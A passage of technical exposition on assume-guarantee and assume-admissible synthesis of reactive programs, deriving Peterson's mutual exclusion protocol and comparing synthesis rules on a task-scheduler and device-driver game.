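P₁ and P₂ are the two programs with all these options still open. A *refinement* P₁′ of P₁ keeps only some of the options. It may add variables, but it never does anything P₁ could not do. The task is to find refinements P₁′ and P₂′ that work, and the answer depends on how we define "work".

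### Too much trust and too little

*Weak co-synthesis* assumes full cooperation. It asks for a P₁′ and a P₂′ that together satisfy Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂ under every fair scheduler.

In one solution, process 1 waits while turn = 2, process 2 waits while turn = 1, and both always ask again after a visit. Since process 1 sets turn to 2 when it asks, it can enter only after process 2 has asked too, and vice versa. The processes therefore alternate strictly, and neither starves as long as both keep asking. But process 2's specification also allows it to enter once and then do other work forever, in which case process 1 asks, sets turn to 2 and waits indefinitely. The solution is therefore correct with the original process 2, but not with every process 2 that meets the specification.

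*Classical co-synthesis* assumes no cooperation. It requires a P₁′ that satisfies Φ₁ when it runs with the unrefined P₂, whatever options P₂ takes, and a P₂′ that satisfies Φ₂ when it runs with P₁.

This has no solution. If process 1 never enters its critical section, it starves, which violates Φ₁. If it enters, the scheduler can pause it there and give process 2 enough steps to ask for entry. Asking sets turn to 1, so if process 2 waits only while turn = 2, it enters immediately. Both processes are then in their critical sections, which also violates Φ₁.

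To win in this way, however, process 2 has to break mutual exclusion, which is half of its own specification. *Assume-guarantee synthesis* removes this kind of opponent. It asks for refinements P₁′ and P₂′ such that, under every fair scheduler,

- (a) P₁′ and P₂ together satisfy Φ₂ → Φ₁;
- (b) P₁ and P₂′ together satisfy Φ₁ → Φ₂;
- (c) P₁′ and P₂′ together satisfy Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂.

Condition (a) still considers every behaviour of process 2, but requires process 1 to meet its specification only in runs where process 2 meets its own. Conditions (a) and (b) alone would allow both processes to fail their specifications, just as the processes writing c and d kept their conditional promises to reach 1 while both values stayed at 0. Condition (c) rules this out by requiring the two processes to satisfy both specifications when they run together.

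The new assumption is still too weak for the two trains. It excludes a train 2 that parks in the tunnel, but not a controller that serves train 2 every time. Train 2 then reaches its goal and train 1 does not, so condition (a) fails. The trains need partners that deliberately hold back for each other, which assume-guarantee synthesis does not assume.

### Eight guards

The assumption is exactly strong enough for mutual exclusion. For each of the eight guards for process 1, Chatterjee and Henzinger look for a process 2 and a fair scheduler that starve process 1 without violating Φ₂.

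| Process 1 waits while | How process 2 can starve it and still meet Φ₂ |
|---|---|
| flag[1] | Ask again after every visit |
| flag[2] | Ask again after every visit |
| turn = 1 | Ask again after every visit |
| flag[1] and turn = 1 | Ask again after every visit |
| flag[2] and turn = 1 | Ask again after every visit |
| turn = 2 | Enter once, then never ask again |
| flag[1] and turn = 2 | Enter once, then never ask again |
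| flag[2] and turn = 2 | Impossible |

With any of the top five guards, process 2 can keep process 1 waiting forever by repeatedly asking to enter. Suppose process 1 asks first. Process 2 then asks, which sets turn to 1, and enters at once because its own guard is "flag[2] and turn = 2". It leaves and asks again before the scheduler gives process 1 a step. Both flags are now up and turn is 1, so each of the five guards is true and process 1 keeps waiting. Process 2 enters again, and the cycle repeats. The scheduler is fair because process 1 gets infinitely many steps, but process 1 always checks its guard when the guard is true.

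The next two guards fail in the same way as strict alternation. Process 2 can request entry first and process 1 second, which leaves turn at 2. Process 2 waits only while turn = 1, so it enters the critical section, leaves, and never requests entry again. Turn then stays at 2, and process 1 waits forever.

With the guard "flag[2] and turn = 2", process 1 waits only while process 2 is asking to enter and has priority. If process 2 meets Φ₂, it eventually enters, leaves and lowers its flag. If it never asks again, flag[2] stays false. If it does ask again, it sets turn to 1, and turn keeps this value because only process 1 could change it back and process 1 is waiting. In both cases, process 1 enters at its next step. To block process 1 for good, process 2 would have to violate Φ₂ by keeping its flag up and staying out of the critical section itself, for example by waiting for its own flag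 to drop.

By symmetry, process 2 has to wait while flag[1] is true and turn = 1. The pair satisfies condition (c) as well. When both flags are up, the process that wrote to turn last has given priority to the other and must wait, so they cannot both get in. The variable does the job that the transponder address does in TCAS: it breaks ties by a value that both sides read in the same way. This is the mutual exclusion protocol that Gary Peterson published in 1981, and Chatterjee and Henzinger's method derives it from the two specifications. (The listing of the finished protocol in their paper has the two values of turn exchanged in the guards, which would let both processes in. Their case analysis gives the correct guards.)

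Condition (a) does not protect process 1 if process 2 crashes with its flag up while it has priority. The crash violates Φ₂, even though the obstruction is unintentional, and process 1 waits forever.

### Secure equilibria

Checking 64 pairs by hand is possible, but a general method needs an algorithm. Chatterjee and Henzinger looked for one in game theory, by studying equilibria of games in which the players' goals only partly conflict. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Which outcomes count as better depends on how the players rank them.

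Write (1, 0) for the outcome in which player 1 reaches its goal and player 2 does not, and similarly for the others. Each player ranks its own success first and, where that is equal, the other's failure. So player 1 ranks the outcomes, from best to worst,

(1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 0), (0, 1).

A *secure equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium for these rankings. When both players succeed, player 1 could improve only by moving to (1, 0) and player 2 only by moving to (0, 1), so their strategies form a secure equilibrium if neither player can make the other fail and still succeed itself.

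This ranking makes the players somewhat malicious, which is unusual in economics, where a player is normally indifferent to the others' results. For a designer, assuming malice is a precaution, because an ordinary Nash equilibrium with outcome (1, 1) rules out only changes of strategy that benefit the player making them. It offers no protection against a partner that can harm others without harming itself.

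The threat that holds a secure equilibrium together is *retaliation*. As Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman, in *Strategy Logic*, describe it, if player 2 abandons the cooperation and makes player 1 fail, player 1 can make player 2 fail in return. ATL does not state this directly. The formula ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩(Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂) requires two strategies that succeed together, but not that player 1's half of the plan also protects player 1 when player 2 departs from it. Strategy logic allows formulas to name strategies. With x and x′ for strategies of player 1, and y and y′ for strategies of player 2, the condition is

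∃x ∃y [ (Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂)(x, y) ∧ ∀y′ (Φ₂ → Φ₁)(x, y′) ∧ ∀x′ (Φ₁ → Φ₂)(x′, y) ].

The same x appears in the cooperative part and in the part that covers player 2's departures. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that ATL* can express formulas of this simple kind, although the translation may be doubly exponentially longer.

For two players without a scheduler, the three parts of the formula are conditions (c), (a) and (b), in that order. The retaliation is hardly visible in Peterson's protocol because process 1 never acts against its partner. Its guard only ensures that the partner cannot lock it out without staying out of the critical section too.

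### The game with a scheduler

The scheduler is the game's third player. In each round it picks a process, and that process changes its variables. Because the game is turn-based, if a coalition cannot enforce an outcome, the remaining players can prevent it. The scheduler can always achieve its goal, Fair, which is that both processes get infinitely many turns.

Two of the three problems can be written directly in the notation from the aircraft case. Weak co-synthesis has a solution exactly when ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩(Fair → Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂) is true in the initial state. Classical co-synthesis has one exactly when ⟨⟨1⟩⟩(Fair → Φ₁) and ⟨⟨2⟩⟩(Fair → Φ₂) are both true there.

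For assume-guarantee synthesis, Chatterjee and Henzinger compute five regions of the game:

- U₁ = ⟨⟨1⟩⟩(Fair → Φ₁), the states from which process 1 succeeds whatever the others do, and U₂ likewise for process 2;
- Z₁ = ⟨⟨1,3⟩⟩(Fair ∧ Φ₁ ∧ ¬Φ₂), computed inside U₁, and Z₂ likewise inside U₂;
- W = ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩(Fair → Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂), computed after deleting Z₁ and Z₂.

In Z₁, process 1 can guarantee its own goal and, with the scheduler's help, can also make process 2 fail. Cooperation cannot last there, because process 1 ranks (1, 0) above (1, 1). After these states are removed, W contains the states from which the two processes can succeed together.

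The proof that W is the right region works by constructing the strategies. Where one process can succeed alone, it does so, and the other plays to succeed whenever the first does. Where neither can succeed alone, they follow a joint plan. If one departs from the plan, the other works with the scheduler to make the departing process fail.

### What the scheduler's help is worth

That last step is doubtful. Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur (2015), in *Assume-Admissible Synthesis*, object that secure equilibria do not capture assume-guarantee synthesis, which leaves the correctness of the algorithm unclear. An equilibrium of the three-player game includes a strategy for the scheduler, so a threat may work only because this particular scheduler carries it out, but conditions (a) and (b) must hold for every fair scheduler.

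A small game in which process 1 never has a choice shows the difference. On its first turn, process 2 either settles or starts a race. If it settles, both processes reach their goals. If it starts a race, the next two turns decide the result. A process that gets both turns reaches its goal and the other fails. If each process gets one turn, both fail.

Suppose process 2 settles, and the scheduler's strategy is to divide the turns equally if a race starts. This is a secure equilibrium in which both processes succeed. Process 2 would miss its own goal by racing. Chatterjee and Henzinger define the scheduler's objectives as fairness first and then as few successes as possible, and it cannot improve its result once process 2 has settled. The starting state also lies in W. But a different scheduler, equally fair in the long run, might give process 2 both turns of the race. Process 2 would then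 succeed, and process 1 would fail, unable to retaliate. Condition (a) is therefore false, and assume-guarantee synthesis has no solution here, although the algorithm reports one.

The derivation of Peterson's protocol survives, because the case analysis of the guards checks the conditions directly and never uses the algorithm.

Brenguier and colleagues give an alternative algorithm for any number of players. For each player i, let Vᵢ be the set of states from which i has a strategy that ensures i meets its goal whenever all the others meet theirs. A solution exists if and only if some run satisfies every goal and never leaves any of the sets Vᵢ. The players follow this run. If player j departs from it, the new state is still in Vᵢ for every other player i, because the previous state was in Vᵢ and player i had no choice there. Player i can then switch to its strategy from that state.

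The proof assumes that no goal depends on a finite beginning of the run. Mutual exclusion does, but adding a variable that records whether a violation has occurred solves this.

In this version every participant is a player with a strategy, so the joint success concerns a single run, whereas condition (c) covers all fair schedulers. The same argument works if one replaces the run by a joint strategy. With V₁ = ⟨⟨1⟩⟩(Fair ∧ Φ₂ → Φ₁) and V₂ defined in the same way, the test becomes

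⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩( □(V₁ ∧ V₂) ∧ (Fair → Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂) ).

It gives the correct answer for the race, because the starting state is not in V₁. (Brenguier and colleagues raise a different objection to retaliation as such, and propose their own rule in its place, which belongs to the case of the task scheduler.)

### Two simplified games instead of one large one

The game graph soon becomes too large to solve, so Chatterjee and Henzinger provide rules for solving simpler games in its place.

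An abstraction merges the states of the game into groups. In the merged game, process 1 can move from one group to another only if every state in the first group has such a move, while the other players can make a move if at least one state has it. This makes the game harder for process 1, so a strategy with which process 1 wins the merged game also wins the original.

The rule for safety goals uses two merged games, one conservative for process 1 and the other for process 2. If both have a winning secure equilibrium at the groups containing a given state, the original game has one at that state. Fairness doesn't matter here because a safety violation shows up after finitely many steps. Using two games lets each drop different details. The game for process 1 can model roughly whatever matters only to process 2, and vice versa, so both can be smaller than a single merged game for both processes.

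If the processes have no choices left and the scheduler makes every decision, synthesis becomes verification, and the rule becomes the classical assume-guarantee rule for safety, which Rajeev Alur and Henzinger had published in 1999. The objection about the scheduler does not apply in this case, because an equilibrium in which both processes succeed means that no run violates either goal. In the general case, the rule yields a secure equilibrium, and the objection still applies.

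For goals of the form □◇B, which require visiting states in B infinitely often, Chatterjee and Henzinger use three merged games. They use two to approximate V₁ and V₂, and the third to look for a joint strategy that stays inside both approximations and meets both goals. This is an abstract form of the corrected test above, so their rule for these goals already avoids the problem.

### Signing a contract

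Two people signing a contract over a network are in a similar position to the two processes. Each wants the other's signature, and whoever signs first may get nothing in return. *Fair exchange* protocols address this, usually with the help of a trusted third party. A *non-repudiation* protocol also gives each side evidence, so neither can later deny having taken part.

In *Assume-guarantee synthesis for digital contract signing*, Chatterjee and Raman (2013) wrote the objectives of the two signers and the third party as temporal formulas, and proved that a protocol that meets them is fair. Of the three versions of co-synthesis they compared, only assume-guarantee synthesis succeeds on this problem. The weak and classical versions fail, probably for much the same reasons as in mutual exclusion. Weak co-synthesis assumes that everyone cooperates, so almost any exchange of signatures works, including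 one that a cheat could exploit. Classical co-synthesis lets the others do anything, and then no protocol can force them to sign.

Chatterjee and Raman proved that every solution of assume-guarantee synthesis is free of attacks, in the sense that no subset of the participants can violate the objectives of the others. They also tested two published protocols and found that the non-repudiation protocol of Kremer and Markowitch is a solution, while the certified mail protocol of Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, which has known vulnerabilities, is not. The definition was not designed for cryptography but separated the two protocols correctly, although two is a small sample.

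The method also produced a new protocol that is symmetric and attack-free, whereas for mutual exclusion it had only rediscovered Peterson's algorithm. Chatterjee and Raman add that the solutions can be computed efficiently as secure equilibria of three-player games. Brenguier and colleagues' objection applies to that claim, but not to judgments about a given protocol, which one can check directly against the conditions.

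### Programs with private variables

The algorithms so far assume that each process can read all of the other's variables. Real programs keep some variables private, and a method that ignores this may return a protocol that can't be implemented. For mutual exclusion, for example, it might let process 1 enter its critical section whenever process 2 is busy with other work, which process 1 can't observe. Chatterjee and Henzinger avoided this problem by supplying the eight candidate guards themselves, but that solved a good part of the synthesis problem in advance.

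*Assume-Guarantee Synthesis for Concurrent Reactive Programs with Partial Information* (Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) presents the first working tool for assume-guarantee synthesis. The tool respects private variables. The user writes a *sketch*, a program with holes, and lists the variables that each hole's content may depend on. The tool then fills the holes.

With private variables and unlimited memory, the problem is undecidable even for safety goals, like the distributed problems in the voting case. Bloem and colleagues therefore adapt bounded synthesis, limiting the number of extra memory variables and raising the limit step by step. For a fixed limit, the problem is NP-complete for safety goals and PSPACE-complete for arbitrary goals in temporal logic, which means that solving it takes memory polynomial in the size of the input.

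For each limit, the tool writes the problem as logical constraints and passes them to Z3, a program that looks for values and functions that satisfy them. The unknowns are the contents of the holes and the rules for updating the memory.

1. Translate the goal into an automaton that follows the run and has certain *rejecting* states. A run violates the goal if it can lead the automaton through rejecting states infinitely often.
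2. Require a number for every reachable combination of program state and automaton state. The number must never fall from one step to the next, and it must rise at each step into a rejecting state.
3. Do this separately for conditions (a), (b) and (c), using the same unknown functions in all three.

There are only finitely many combinations, so the numbers cannot rise forever. If Z3 finds suitable numbers, no run visits rejecting states infinitely often, and the goal holds. Because the constraints express the three conditions directly, the tool does not depend on secure equilibria.

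### What the tool found

Bloem and colleagues first gave the tool a sketch of Peterson's protocol with holes in place of the guards. When each process could read every variable, the tool found a solution in 26 seconds, but the guards were seemingly arbitrary functions of all the variables, including the other process's program position. With the guards limited to turn and the other process's flag, and with full cooperation assumed, the tool took 7 seconds and produced half of Peterson's protocol. Process 1 had the right guard, but process 2 waited while turn = 1 whether or not process 1 had requested entry, so process 2 would starve if process 1 stopped. With conditions (a) to (c) in force, the tool took 19 seconds and found Peterson's protocol, the only solution under these limits.

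They then removed the variable turn and had the tool synthesize a replacement from one bit of memory. This took 19 seconds, but the result was so convoluted that the researchers had to draw a graph of all its runs to convince themselves that it worked. So they requested the solution with the fewest memory updates. In that solution, each process did other work forever after its first visit, so the protocol had to work only once. The sketch had left the length of the other work open, and a program that never returns meets the specification. When they let the environment choose that length, the tool took 74 seconds to find a simple protocol that ignores both flags. The bit acts as a token. Each process passes it to the other after its visit and keeps passing it while busy with other work, so a process that stops requesting access does not block the other.

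The conditions also make programs easier to change. Condition (a) covers every refinement of the original process 2, so a developer can replace process 2 with another version that meets Φ₂ without checking process 1 again. Bloem and colleagues tried this by adding a variable to process 2 that had to be true infinitely often and false infinitely often. Solving the original problem and then extending process 2 took 19 + 55 = 74 seconds, compared with 263 seconds for solving the extended problem from the beginning.

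The other tests show what can go wrong without the conditions. Two processes share files, and each can download only while the other uploads. Each must download infinitely often and give the other infinitely many chances to do so. One solution allowed under full cooperation works only if neither process ever uploads and downloads at the same time. If one starts doing both, which its own specification allows, the other keeps uploading and never downloads again. Assume-guarantee synthesis found a solution without this weakness within a second.

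In another test, one process fills the first of two buffers while the other empties the second, and then they swap. The tool had to find waiting conditions that keep them from using the same place in the same buffer at once. The last test is a simplified version of a real bug in a Linux kernel driver. One process opens sessions and another closes them, and with unlucky timing the driver can be marked as off while a session is open. The tool had to find which neighbouring instructions must run without interruption. For this test, each specification also had to require that a process lets the other move infinitely often, since a process could otherwise prevent the bug by never allowing an interruption. The driver is the only case in which cooperative and assume-guarantee synthesis led to the same program.

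The table gives the times on an ordinary notebook.

| Problem | Full cooperation | Assume-guarantee synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Peterson's protocol, limited guards | 7 s | 19 s |
| Two buffers, 3 places each | 4 s | 5 s |
| Two buffers, 7 places each | 31 s | 47 s |
| Two buffers, 8 places each | 636 s | 1,097 s |
| Two buffers, 15 places each | 447 s | 877 s |
| Linux driver | 35 s | 54 s |

The extra conditions at most tripled the running time, a modest increase for a process that does not depend on one particular partner. The size of the problem matters far more. The time jumps whenever the counters for the buffer positions need another bit, and going from seven places to eight increased it more than twentyfold. Although all of these programs are only about a dozen lines long, a buffer with eight places took 18 minutes.

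## A task scheduler and a device driver: how far to trust a partner's goals

Assume-guarantee synthesis produced a good mutual exclusion protocol partly because each process had only eight guards to choose from. When components may use any strategy, the same three conditions also allow pairs of strategies that no engineer would install. Brenguier and colleagues show this with a device driver that sends requests to a task scheduler. They try the existing rules on this example, then propose a new one.

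### Requests and grants

The driver moves at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and the scheduler at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on. On its turn the driver may request task 1 (r₁), task 2 (r₂), both or neither. The scheduler responds by granting task 1 (q₁) or task 2 (q₂), which means running it. The scheduler's specification is

Sched = □(r₁ → ○q₁ ∨ ○○○q₁) ∧ □(r₂ → ○○○q₂) ∧ □¬(q₁ ∧ q₂).

It must grant a request for task 1 on its next turn or the one after. It must grant a request for task 2 exactly three steps later, and it may never grant both tasks at once. The driver's specification is

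Driver = □(r₁ → ○(¬r₁ W q₁)) ∧ □(r₂ → ○(¬r₂ W q₂)) ∧ □◇r₁ ∧ □◇r₂.

Here p W q ("p unless q") means that p stays true until q becomes true, or forever if q never does. So the driver must not repeat a pending request, and must request each task infinitely often.

A simple scheduler, called the *on-time scheduler* here, works with any driver that never repeats a pending request. It grants task 2 when a request for it is three steps old, and otherwise grants task 1 if a request for task 1 is pending. It postpones task 1 only when task 2 is due. The driver cannot have requested task 2 again on its last move, because the earlier request was still pending, so the scheduler can grant task 1 on its next turn.

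But it is not a winning strategy, and neither side has one. If the driver requests both tasks on every turn, the scheduler has to grant task 2 at steps 3, 5, 7 and so on, which leaves no turn to grant the task 1 request made at step 2. If the scheduler never grants anything, the driver can request each task only once without breaking its rule against repeats, so it cannot request either infinitely often.

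### Succeeding by making the partner fail

Since the scheduler cannot guarantee Sched outright, its designer might settle for Driver → Sched. The on-time scheduler satisfies this formula, but so does an *idle scheduler*, which never grants anything and so makes Driver false in every run. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a coach who promises to win a match as long as no player on the team gets injured, and then injures one.

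The idle scheduler can exploit the weakness of plain implication without predicting its partner's failure, because it causes that failure itself. In the example of the two copying processes, the weakness looked harmless in practice because a component could exploit it only by predicting that its partner would fail.

The stronger contract from that case, Driver ⊳ Sched, does rule out the idle scheduler. Three steps after a request for task 2, Sched has failed, while the run so far is still consistent with Driver. But this works only because the scheduler has deadlines. If it just had to grant every request eventually, □(r → ◇q), an idle scheduler would never fail at any particular step, so it would satisfy the contract again. Bloem and colleagues show the same for a similar specification.

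Another precaution is to limit what a designer may assume. Bloem and colleagues describe a guideline by Nicolás D'Ippolito, Victor Braberman, Nir Piterman and Sebastian Uchitel, under which the environment must be able to make the assumption true whatever the system does. One can check this by swapping the roles and looking for a winning strategy for the environment. Driver fails the check because the driver cannot keep making requests without grants, but its first half, which forbids repeating a pending request, passes. The on-time scheduler relies only on that half. Once the scheduler guarantees Sched, the driver can rely on grants and keep making requests, so the two no longer depend on each other in a circle.

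Here it is easy to see which half to keep. The next case is about computing such assumptions. Bloem and colleagues consider the guideline rather strong because it rules out any assumption that the partner can meet only with the component's help.

### Leaving the partner a way to succeed

One can also keep the assumption and restrict the strategy. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, describe two robots in a maze of six cells. The first robot has to keep visiting two opposite corners, on the assumption that the second keeps visiting the other two, and both have to pass through the middle. An existing synthesis tool, slugs, produced a first robot that drives into one of the second robot's corners and stays there, which satisfies the specification by making the assumption false.

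Majumdar and colleagues require a strategy to be *non-conflicting*, which means that after every finite part of a run, the environment can still continue in some way that meets its liveness assumptions. The idle scheduler fails this test at the start, because a driver that may not repeat pending requests soon has none left to make. One cannot add the requirement to the specification as another temporal formula, because it concerns the continuations that remain open, and a single trace does not show them. It has to go into the algorithm. Theirs handles specifications in the form called GR(1), in which the liveness part is

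□◇A₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇Aₘ → □◇G₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇Gₙ.

It needs four nested fixed-point computations where the standard algorithm needs three, but the running time is still at most quadratic in the size of the game.

Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer (2015), in *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis*, define a scale of cooperation between a system and its environment. Given an assumption A and a guarantee G, a system may make a condition on A and G true on every run, or it may only keep the condition possible, so that after every finite part of a run some continuation satisfies it. Combining these requirements gives 128 candidates, of which only 15 differ in meaning.

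Their example is an IT firm that promises to replace a customer's broken computer, or else to repair it and bring free printing supplies (the guarantee G). The contract assumes that every traffic blockade on the way eventually clears (the assumption A). A firm that blocks the road itself and does nothing else makes A false, so it satisfies A → G, at the lowest correct level. A firm that leaves the road open and sends a technician with supplies also keeps A possible. A firm that always delivers a new computer guarantees G without relying on A.

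The systems that Bloem and colleagues synthesise work at the highest level available, and move up if the environment makes a higher one possible. Synthesis takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, as it does for temporal formulas in general. In the scheduler example, the idle scheduler and the on-time one both stay at the lowest correct level, because a driver can request both tasks on two turns in a row. A scheduler that respects Sched grants at most one of them in between, so the driver repeats a pending request, and no continuation can satisfy Driver. If the rules of the game prevent such repeats, the on-time scheduler guarantees Sched and keeps Driver possible, and the idle one does neither.

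Both methods protect the partner's chance to succeed, but they do not suppose that the partner has goals and pursues them.

### A fixed script and mutual sabotage

*Rational synthesis*, which Dana Fisman, Orna Kupferman and Yoad Lustig introduced in 2010, relies on the partners' goals. One component, the system, fixes its strategy, and the others respond with an equilibrium, such as a Nash equilibrium. The existential version requires the system to meet its specification under at least one such response, and the universal version requires it under all of them. If the driver is the only other component, its response is an equilibrium if it satisfies Driver, or if no response can satisfy it.

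The existential version allows even an idle scheduler. No driver can succeed against it, so every driver strategy is an equilibrium, including one that never makes a request, and in that run the scheduler misses no deadline. The universal version rules the idle scheduler out because making a request is also an equilibrium strategy for the driver, and the idle scheduler would then miss the deadline.

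Brenguier and colleagues then construct a pair of strategies that satisfies every earlier rule except unconditional winning. The two components follow a script of six steps and repeat it for ever:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | r₁ | | r₂ | | nothing | |
| Scheduler | | q₁ | | nothing | | q₂ |

If the driver departs from the script, the scheduler never grants anything again. If the scheduler departs from it, the driver requests both tasks on every later turn.

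The script satisfies both specifications, so the pair passes under full cooperation. If the driver departs from the script, Driver fails, so the scheduler's half satisfies Driver → Sched in every run. Likewise, the driver's half satisfies Sched → Driver in every run. The pair therefore meets the conditions of assume-guarantee synthesis. It also satisfies universal rational synthesis, because a driver facing this scheduler can succeed only by following the script, so every equilibrium follows the script.

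But such a system would be unusable. A real driver requests a task when a program needs it. The first time it does so out of order, the scheduler stops for good, although it could easily have granted the request. Secure equilibria depend on this kind of retaliation, which was hardly visible in Peterson's protocol.

The pair is also fragile because a second script, with the same threats, might start with task 2. If one firm builds the scheduler from the first script and another builds the driver from the second, the components sabotage each other from the first step, even though both firms applied the rule correctly. The two crews that follow good but different plans have the same problem.

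### Dominated strategies

The rule that Brenguier and colleagues propose removes such threats by comparing each strategy with the alternatives open to the same component. A strategy σ′ *dominates* σ if it meets the component's specification against every behaviour of the others against which σ does, and against at least one more. A strategy is *admissible* if no other strategy dominates it. *Assume-admissible synthesis* asks for a strategy for each component that

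1. is admissible, and
2. meets the component's specification against all admissible strategies of the others.

The scripted scheduler is not admissible. Once it has stopped granting, it can still meet Sched only if no request is pending and the driver makes no more. A scheduler that switches to on-time behaviour at that point would also grant nothing in those runs, so it meets Sched in all of them and in many others. The scripted driver is not admissible either, because repeating a pending request always violates its own specification, while waiting might still satisfy it. According to Brenguier and colleagues, the driver's admissible strategies are those that never repeat a pending request and always eventually make a new one after a grant.

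The on-time scheduler meets Sched against all of these drivers, so it is one of many solutions. When the only pending request is a new one for task 1, a scheduler may grant it at once or on its next turn. But when it has just received requests for both tasks, it must grant task 1 immediately, because its next turn belongs to task 2.

One solution for the driver is to request one task at a time, wait until the scheduler has granted it and the deadline has passed, and then request the other. No admissible scheduler will miss such a request, because missing it would mean certain failure.

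The table shows which rules allow each scheduler, if it has the most suitable driver as its partner.

| Rule | Idle | Scripted | On-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | no | yes | yes |
| Unconditional winning | no | no | no |
| Winning under hypothesis (Driver → Sched) | yes | yes | yes |
| Assume-guarantee synthesis | no | yes | yes |
| Rational synthesis, existential | yes | yes | yes |
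| Rational synthesis, universal | no | yes | yes |
| Assume-admissible synthesis | no | no | yes |

A *dominant* strategy does at least as well as every alternative against every behaviour of the others. The driver has none, so we can't ask for the best strategy instead of one that nothing beats. For example, two admissible drivers could differ only in whether they repeat a request straight after a grant or one turn later. One scheduler could keep granting to the first and stop granting to the second, and another could do the reverse, so neither driver always does at least as well as the other.

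### Why separately chosen strategies fit together

Suppose each firm picks any strategy that satisfies the two conditions for its own component. The first condition ensures that every component plays an admissible strategy. The second ensures that each component meets its specification against any admissible strategies the others play. So all the specifications hold without the firms having to agree on a plan. Each firm needs to know the others' specifications and the rules of the game, but not which strategies the others chose.

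Brenguier and colleagues call such a set of solutions *rectangular*, because it contains every combination of the individual solutions. Of the other rules they compare, only unconditional winning and universal rational synthesis with dominant strategies share this feature. Their rule also allows substitution, meaning that if some components switch to other admissible strategies, even ones that are not solutions themselves, the remaining components still meet their specifications.

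The first condition is necessary. Brenguier and colleagues construct a small game in which each player has a bad move that does no harm as long as the other plays admissibly. Each bad move passes the second condition, which tests it only against admissible partners. But if both players make their bad moves, both fail.

The drawback of this independence is that the assume-admissible rule has a solution less often than assume-guarantee synthesis. With two players, any game that has an assume-admissible solution also has an assume-guarantee one, but some games have only the latter. Components that can succeed only by agreeing on a plan in advance, like the two aircraft, may get no solution from the rule.

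### Finding the admissible strategies

The definition requires comparing infinitely many strategies, so an algorithm needs another way to recognise the admissible ones. Brenguier and colleagues explain their method with a three-state game.

- In s₁, player 1 can stay, go to s₂ or go to s₃.
- In s₂, player 2 can go to s₁ or s₃.
- No move leaves s₃.

Player 1's goal is □◇s₂ and player 2's is □◇s₁. Both succeed if the game keeps moving between s₁ and s₂, but neither has a winning strategy, because either player can send the game to s₃.

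A state has value 1 for a player who has a winning strategy from it, −1 if no run from it can meet the player's goal, and 0 otherwise. For both players, s₁ and s₂ have value 0 and s₃ has value −1. An admissible strategy never makes a move that lowers the player's own value, so a player using one never moves to s₃. Player 2's only remaining move from s₂ is to s₁.

Player 1 could stay in s₁ forever. This keeps the value at 0 but fails against every player 2, while a strategy that keeps going to s₂ succeeds against a helpful one. Under an admissible strategy, a run that stays at value 0 must either meet the player's goal or keep returning to states where another player can choose between at least two moves that leave the goal possible. Player 1 has no such states here, because player 2 has only one move that leaves player 1's goal possible. Player 1's admissible strategies therefore keep going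 to s₂ as long as player 2 keeps returning the game to s₁. Player 1 may wait ten steps before each move or none, and both players still succeed.

These conditions turn the search into one ordinary game per player. The player must keep to runs that an admissible strategy could produce, and must achieve the goal if the others also keep to such runs. For goals of the form □◇B, Brenguier and colleagues can decide in polynomial time whether a solution exists. For goals that may depend in any way on which states a run visits infinitely often, the problem is PSPACE-complete. Since the algorithm finds each player's strategy separately, it can also use a different simplified game for each player, as Chatterjee and Henzinger did for two processes.

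### Partners who are faulty, irrational or badly described

The assume-admissible rule gives no guarantee when the driver has a bug, and the damage depends on the bug. Suppose the on-time scheduler has to postpone task 1, and the driver wrongly repeats its request for task 1. If there is no conflicting request for task 2, the next grant of task 1 is in time for both requests. But if the driver repeats a pending request for task 2 and requests task 1 at the same moment, the scheduler must miss a deadline. Sched is then false whatever happens, so every continuation is admissible, including never granting anything again.

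Bloem and colleagues describe the same danger in their 2014 survey. Their example is a flight control system that is correct when fewer than 100 planes arrive. If 100 or more arrive, it may stop serving planes altogether and still satisfy its specification. They want systems to be correct, to do as well as possible when assumptions fail, to keep trying when success is no longer certain, and to cooperate. None of the approaches they reviewed did all four.

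Which strategies are admissible depends on the partner's goal as the designer wrote it down, and a mistake there is harder to notice than a bug. If the real driver has no rule against repeating requests, then requesting both tasks on every turn meets its real goal, and the on-time scheduler fails against it. A cautious designer can give a partner they doubt a specification that is always true. No strategy then dominates any other, so all of them are admissible, and the scheduler would have to win against every one, which is impossible. Majumdar and colleagues note that admissible play is a stronger assumption than theirs, which is only that the environment meets its liveness assumptions if the system does not prevent it.

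Rational synthesis assumes even more about the other components. Bloem and colleagues object that it proposes a strategy to each component and relies on the component to follow it because it has no incentive to change. But a component may change without an incentive, for instance when its supplier replaces it with a new version.

However, ignoring a partner's goals altogether can be too strict. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that must never cause a death, and suggests that requiring this for every possible behaviour of the people around it is too cautious.

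*The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2025) also looks at which equilibria to accept. It considers equilibria in which many agents meet their goals, and Pareto optimal ones, where no other run would let the same agents and at least one more succeed. Requiring Pareto optimality would rule out the idle scheduler with its silent driver, since other runs satisfy both specifications, but it would allow the script, in which both components already succeed.

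Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2026), in *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences*, let agents have preferences more complicated than success or failure, as long as an automaton can compare any two runs. Existential rational synthesis, the version that allows the idle scheduler, is then PSPACE-complete. Universal rational synthesis becomes undecidable, although it is decidable for success-or-failure goals. Checking a finished system is easier. If the system has finite memory, one can decide in polynomial space whether its specification holds in some equilibrium, and whether it holds in all of them.

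Agents can also learn their strategies. In *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), they learn at the same time, without a model of the game, and aim for an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy. Failing to find one does not show that the problem has no solution, because proving that could require ruling out every equilibrium.

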